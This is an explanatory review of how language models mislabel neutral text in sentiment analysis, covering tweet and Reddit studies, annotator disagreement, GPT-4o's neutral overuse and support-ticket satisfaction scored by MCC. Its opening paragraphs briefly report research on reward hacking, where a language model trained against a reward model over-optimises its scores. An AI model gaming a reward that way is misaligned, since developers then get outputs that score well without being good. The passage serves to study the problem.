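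Higher accuracy on a fixed test does not reliably predict how well a reward model will work when developers train a language model to raise its scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that reason before they give a score. These models consistently did better on validation tests than models that answer directly, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained a language model against them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore recommends testing such models on text from a language model that has trained against them.

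Developers can also collect new labels for that text and retrain the reward model on them, so that the text is no longer unfamiliar to it. When Ziegler and colleagues tried this on their sentiment task, labellers preferred the version trained with fresh labels only half the time. On summaries, it won 64% of comparisons on one dataset and 65% on the other. According to the survey, repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

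## Neutral messages judged by general-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model can label sentiment without fine-tuning. The developer writes a prompt that names the labels, usually positive, negative and neutral, and adds the message. The model has no labelled examples that show where a particular group of annotators, or a particular company, draws the line between neutral text and mild opinion. It may therefore still have trouble with messages like "That is a private aircraft", as BERT did, even though the prompt includes a neutral label and the model's training data must have included plenty of plain factual text.

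### Neutral tweets and Reddit comments

In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 7,323 tweets and 12,748 Reddit comments that human annotators had labelled neutral. They used six prompts, combining two templates with three label orders, and counted how often each model answered "positive" or "negative". For comparison, they also tested a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on positive, negative and neutral tweets from the same collection.

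| Model | Tweets called positive | Tweets called negative | Tweets, total | Reddit called positive | Reddit called negative | Reddit, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on tweets | 14.3% | 13.0% | 27.3% | 14.0% | 43.2% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1% | 33.3% | 62.5% | 17.1% | 54.5% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 26.5% | 75.7% | 26.1% | 52.0% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6% | 39.1% | 78.7% | 10.6% | 80.6% | 91.3% |
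| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5% | 21.9% | 85.4% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7% | 35.5% | 90.2% | 25.8% | 60.4% | 86.2% |

A program that picked one of the three labels at random would label 67% of neutral texts positive or negative. Only GPT-4 Turbo did better than that on the tweets, and none of the five models did on the Reddit comments. Rewording the prompt didn't help much, since the totals varied across prompts with a standard deviation of only about 4 to 6 points.

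The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In a separate test on 3,000 tweets, a third of them neutral, a Llama 3 model had an F1 of 0.59 for "neutral". An F1 that high requires a recall of at least 42%, but the table implies that Llama found only 24% of the neutral tweets. Perhaps the two tests used different versions of the model or different prompts.

The main test also contained only neutral text, so the only error it could detect was neutral text labelled as something else. A program that answered "neutral" to everything would have scored perfectly.

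RoBERTa's results show a distribution shift. It had seen neutral tweets in training but no neutral Reddit comments, and its error rate rose from 27.3% on the tweets to 57.2% on the comments. A BERT model fine-tuned on the Reddit collection gave a polarity to only 21.0% of the same comments. Most of RoBERTa's extra errors were negative labels, which fits a covariate shift in vocabulary, since words for negative feelings were about twice as common in the Reddit comments as in the tweets. There may also be some concept shift, because the Reddit annotators chose from 27 emotions and used "neutral" when none applied. "Your link is broken" expresses no particular emotion, but someone labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral might well call it negative.

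Even so, RoBERTa made fewer errors on the Reddit comments than any of the prompted models, so neutral examples from a different website seem to have been more useful than no neutral examples.

### Words that accompany the errors

Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call polarity association bias. A model trained on general text learns that certain words and situations usually go with good or bad feelings, then applies these associations to sentences that express neither. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative and explained that the speaker wasn't looking forward to the working week, which the sentence doesn't say.

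To look for such associations, they used LIWC, a program that sorts words into categories such as family, work, leisure and death. A text's score for a category is the percentage of its words that belong to it, so a ten-word tweet with one word about work scores 10 for "work". For each category, they

1. left out the texts that scored zero and grouped the rest by score,
2. computed the share of each group that a model had wrongly called positive, and the share it had wrongly called negative,
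3. gave every text in a group that group's error rate, and
4. calculated the correlation between the scores and the error rates, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Many of the correlations were strong. On the tweets, the correlation between leisure words and wrongly positive labels was 0.74 for Gemma. Llama and GPT-4 were more likely to label a text positive, and less likely to label it negative, when it had more family words.

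These numbers overstate how well the words predict an individual error, because step 3 replaces each text's result with a group average. Suppose the error rate rises steadily from 40% in the lowest-scoring group to 60% in the highest, with the texts spread evenly across the groups. The score's correlation with the group error rates would be close to 1, but its correlation with whether the model got a given text wrong would be only about 0.12.

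Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation also can't establish that the words cause the errors. Tweets with many words for positive feelings may include more mild praise that the annotators labeled neutral, in which case "positive" would be a reasonable answer. In another of their examples, GPT-3.5 called a headline about "Courageous Americans Overcoming Media Pressure To Be Thin" positive. The headline reads like satire, and "neutral" may not be the right label.

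Changing one word at a time would be a more direct test. If "Monday" causes the negative label, then "I'm surprised that it will be Thursday tomorrow" should get a different label. The comparison of France and Afghanistan changed only the country in a sentence about where a film was shot, which left far fewer other explanations for the result.

*Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) examined 68 messages and reviews that models without fine-tuning commonly got wrong. Annotators had labelled 44 of them neutral, and emotional words in otherwise neutral sentences were one cause of the errors. Of the 19 texts that both fine-tuned models and the other models got wrong, 11 were neutral.

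### How far people agree about "neutral"

Chen and colleagues treat the fine-tuned RoBERTa model's 27.3% as an allowance for unreliable labels, and count errors beyond that as evidence of bias. The allowance is probably too small, because fine-tuning also teaches a model its annotators' habits. If the annotators tended to label mild enthusiasm as neutral, RoBERTa would have learned to do the same, but a prompted model could not have.

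*NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) shows how large such differences in habit can be. Two people independently labelled 5,614 sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. Where both gave a usable label, one called 45.0% of the sentences neutral and the other 29.5%. They chose opposite polarities for only 2.4%, so nearly all their disagreements were about whether a sentence expressed an attitude.

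The published totals imply that the second annotator assigned a polarity to about 53% of the sentences that the first had called neutral. Chen and colleagues' measure would count these labels as errors, a rate not far below GPT-4 Turbo's 62.5% on English tweets. If the second annotator's labels are treated as correct instead, the first annotator's error rate is about 28%.

Product reviews labelled neutral often aren't strictly neutral. One "neutral" example from Karakaş and Şimşek tells shoppers to buy a larger size because the item is tight, and calls the quality average. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 70.1% of the neutral reviews in their test as positive and only 16.0% as neutral. The researchers had removed common function words from the reviews before the test. The standard Turkish list of these words includes "ama" ("but"), so the models may have lost one of the best clues that a review is mixed.

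If part of the problem is that the model hasn't seen how the annotators use the label, a few examples in the prompt should help. Schmitt and colleagues tested this on German tweets, after removing the mixed ones. With a single neutral example in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised 51% of the neutral tweets, up from 37%. Some of that gain may have come from the example leading the model to answer "neutral" more often. But when they gave GPT-4o-mini several examples of every label, its F1 rose for all three, and more neutral answers alone would be unlikely to cause that.

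### Current models

The models in Chen and colleagues' test are old. In October 2026, Baral and colleagues tested newer ones on 479 sentences that their two annotators had given the same label (positive, negative or neutral). The prompt repeated the annotators' instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average F1 of 0.896 over the three labels and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 0.891, while the best fine-tuned model, NepBERTa, had 0.877. The differences between Claude and the best fine-tuned models were not statistically significant.

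Baral and colleagues don't report results for neutral sentences separately, but the overall accuracy limits how many of them each model could have missed. Claude got 89.1% of all the sentences right, which leaves about 52 errors. Even if all 52 were on the 167 neutral sentences, Claude would have missed only 31% of them. The same calculation gives at most 32% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 56% for Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model.

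So the strongest current models mostly recognise neutral text when people agree that it is neutral. It is harder to tell whether they do better on disputed cases, because Baral and colleagues removed 1,704 sentences on which the annotators disagreed, mostly over whether a sentence was neutral or expressed a sentiment. Baral and colleagues caution that the benchmark doesn't test the boundary between neutral and positive well. Running the same models on Chen and colleagues' tweets would show how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the cleaner labels.

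More detailed labels are still difficult. In *Quantifying the Affective Gap* (2026), Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on sarcasm but chose the correct emotion from 13 labels only 38% to 40% of the time.

### Too many neutral labels

Language models can also make the opposite error. In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label about 150,000 sentences and phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The rows of the table show the label that the human ratings imply.

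| Human label | GPT-4o: negative | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 82.6% | 16.8% | 0.5% |
| Neutral | 25.1% | 68.0% | 6.9% |
| Positive | 5.0% | 31.3% | 63.6% |

GPT-4o gave a polarity to 18,398 texts that people had rated neutral, and it called 22,804 positive or negative texts neutral. These errors nearly cancel out in the totals. People rated 38% of the texts neutral and GPT-4o labelled 41% neutral, so a developer who compared only those two figures would have missed more than 41,000 disagreements. (The treebank's middle ratings are themselves unreliable, as the relabelling by Potts and colleagues showed.)

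The prompt may have encouraged neutral answers, because its instructions were to judge only the text's content and not to infer sentiment from outside context. For example, "a much funnier film with a similar theme" is a criticism only if GPT-4o, like any reader, knows that the phrase refers to a film other than the one under review.

The subject of the text also matters. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models judge whether tweets were for legal abortion, against it, or neither. Human annotators labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against. Zephyr labelled 27.9% that way and the other two models 43.9% each, with many of the missing tweets labelled "neither". Attitude to an issue isn't the same as sentiment, but the result is evidence against the idea that language models always favour positive or negative labels over neutral ones. Kotte suggests that the models' later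 training, in which developers reward preferred answers, may make them soften strong positions on sensitive topics, but the three models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

### Support tickets and customer satisfaction

All these studies used annotators' judgements of the text as the correct answer. Vidigal (2026), in *From TextBlob to LLM Agents*, instead compared sentiment labels with satisfaction ratings that the customers who wrote the messages gave the service. The data cover five years of technical support at a company that sells software to other businesses, and include over 500 support tickets with 2,500 customer comments from more than 100 organisations.

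Vidigal compared 17 approaches. Twelve were language models from six vendors, prompted for sentiment alone. The others included a sentiment word list, ready-made classifiers, and a language model that labelled sentiment alongside other tasks.

The model with several tasks labelled 69% of its cases neutral. The best of the dedicated models, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 22% neutral. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and far more expensive model, labelled 41% neutral and found fewer of its target cases than Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model in the same family.

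#### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Vidigal measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which suits data in which one outcome is much rarer than the other. For dissatisfied customers, let TP be the number correctly flagged, FN the number missed, FP the number of satisfied customers wrongly flagged, and TN the number correctly left alone. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

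A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1, guessing gives about 0, and a classifier that is always wrong has −1. Suppose 20 of 100 customers are dissatisfied. A program that labels everyone satisfied is 80% accurate, but the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. Another program flags 25 customers, 11 of them correctly. It misses 9 dissatisfied customers and leaves 66 satisfied ones alone, so

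MCC = (11 × 66 − 14 × 9) / √(25 × 20 × 80 × 75) = 600 / 1,732 = 0.35

The second program is only 77% accurate, but it is more useful than the first. Its score is close to 0.347, the best that Vidigal measured. The multi-task model scored −0.018, which is no better than guessing.

Using the neutral label less often can't by itself explain this improvement. If the dedicated model had changed neutral labels to negative ones at random, its MCC would have stayed near zero. The customers' messages must therefore contain some information about their satisfaction, and the dedicated model used some of it.

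#### Why fine-tuning failed

Vidigal also tried fine-tuning 11 times, and every attempt had an MCC of about 0. A model that gives every ticket the same label would score 0. With only about 500 tickets, fine-tuning could plausibly produce such a model, especially if few of the customers were dissatisfied, but other failures could produce the same score.

Fine-tuning worked much better for Chen and colleagues' RoBERTa model, which had been trained on a large collection of tweets. Its task was also easier in one respect, because annotators based the labels on the text alone. A customer's rating can depend on things the messages may not mention, such as how long the repair took or whether the engineer called back.

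### The reader's answer and the writer's

Vidigal found that some dissatisfied customers had sent only administrative requests, with no emotional language for a model to detect. In an invented example, a customer who has waited three weeks for a reply to an earlier question writes "Please add Maria to our account" and later rates the service as poor. A model that labels this message neutral is correct if the researcher judges it by the message's wording, but wrong if the researcher judges it by the customer's rating.

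| Model's label | Compared with annotators' reading (neutral) | Compared with the writer's rating (dissatisfied) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | correct | missed customer |
| Negative | polarity added to neutral text | correct |

The same behaviour can therefore count as a fault in one study and a success in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 may have labelled so many messages neutral because many of them were neutral in tone. Vidigal considers the result consistent with an "alignment tax", the idea that training a model to behave as its developers want reduces some of its abilities. But a model that is better at judging tone could also be worse at predicting satisfaction. The dedicated model that labelled only 22% neutral might look biased towards positive and negative labels if its labels were compared with annotators' labels for the same messages.

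The two studies also differ in their texts, prompts and models, so the standard of correctness can't explain all of the difference in their results. The multi-task model's 69%, for instance, is probably partly due to its prompt, since models that had to judge only sentiment used the neutral label much less.

Writers and readers disagree even when both are asked about the text itself. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled each post. Compared with the writers' own labels, the models' majority answers had an average F1 of 0.40. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two scored 0.28.

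"Neutral" was among the hardest labels for everyone. Many writers chose it for posts in which readers could see signs of emotion. The reverse also happened. One writer introduced a pet dove in two short sentences with a smiley and reported feeling love, excitement and optimism. Li, Zhou and colleagues couldn't rule out that some writers labelled their posts carelessly. Still, Chen and colleagues' study used the same label set for Reddit comments, and outside annotators decided which comments were neutral. Some of the people who wrote those comments would presumably have chosen another label.

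A company that wants to measure the tone of its messages should compare a model with human readers. If it wants to find unhappy customers, it needs ratings from the customers themselves, and it should probably also give the model other information, such as how long each ticket stayed open. If annotators labeled Vidigal's tickets for tone, the results would show how many of the missed customers a reader could have spotted from the messages alone.
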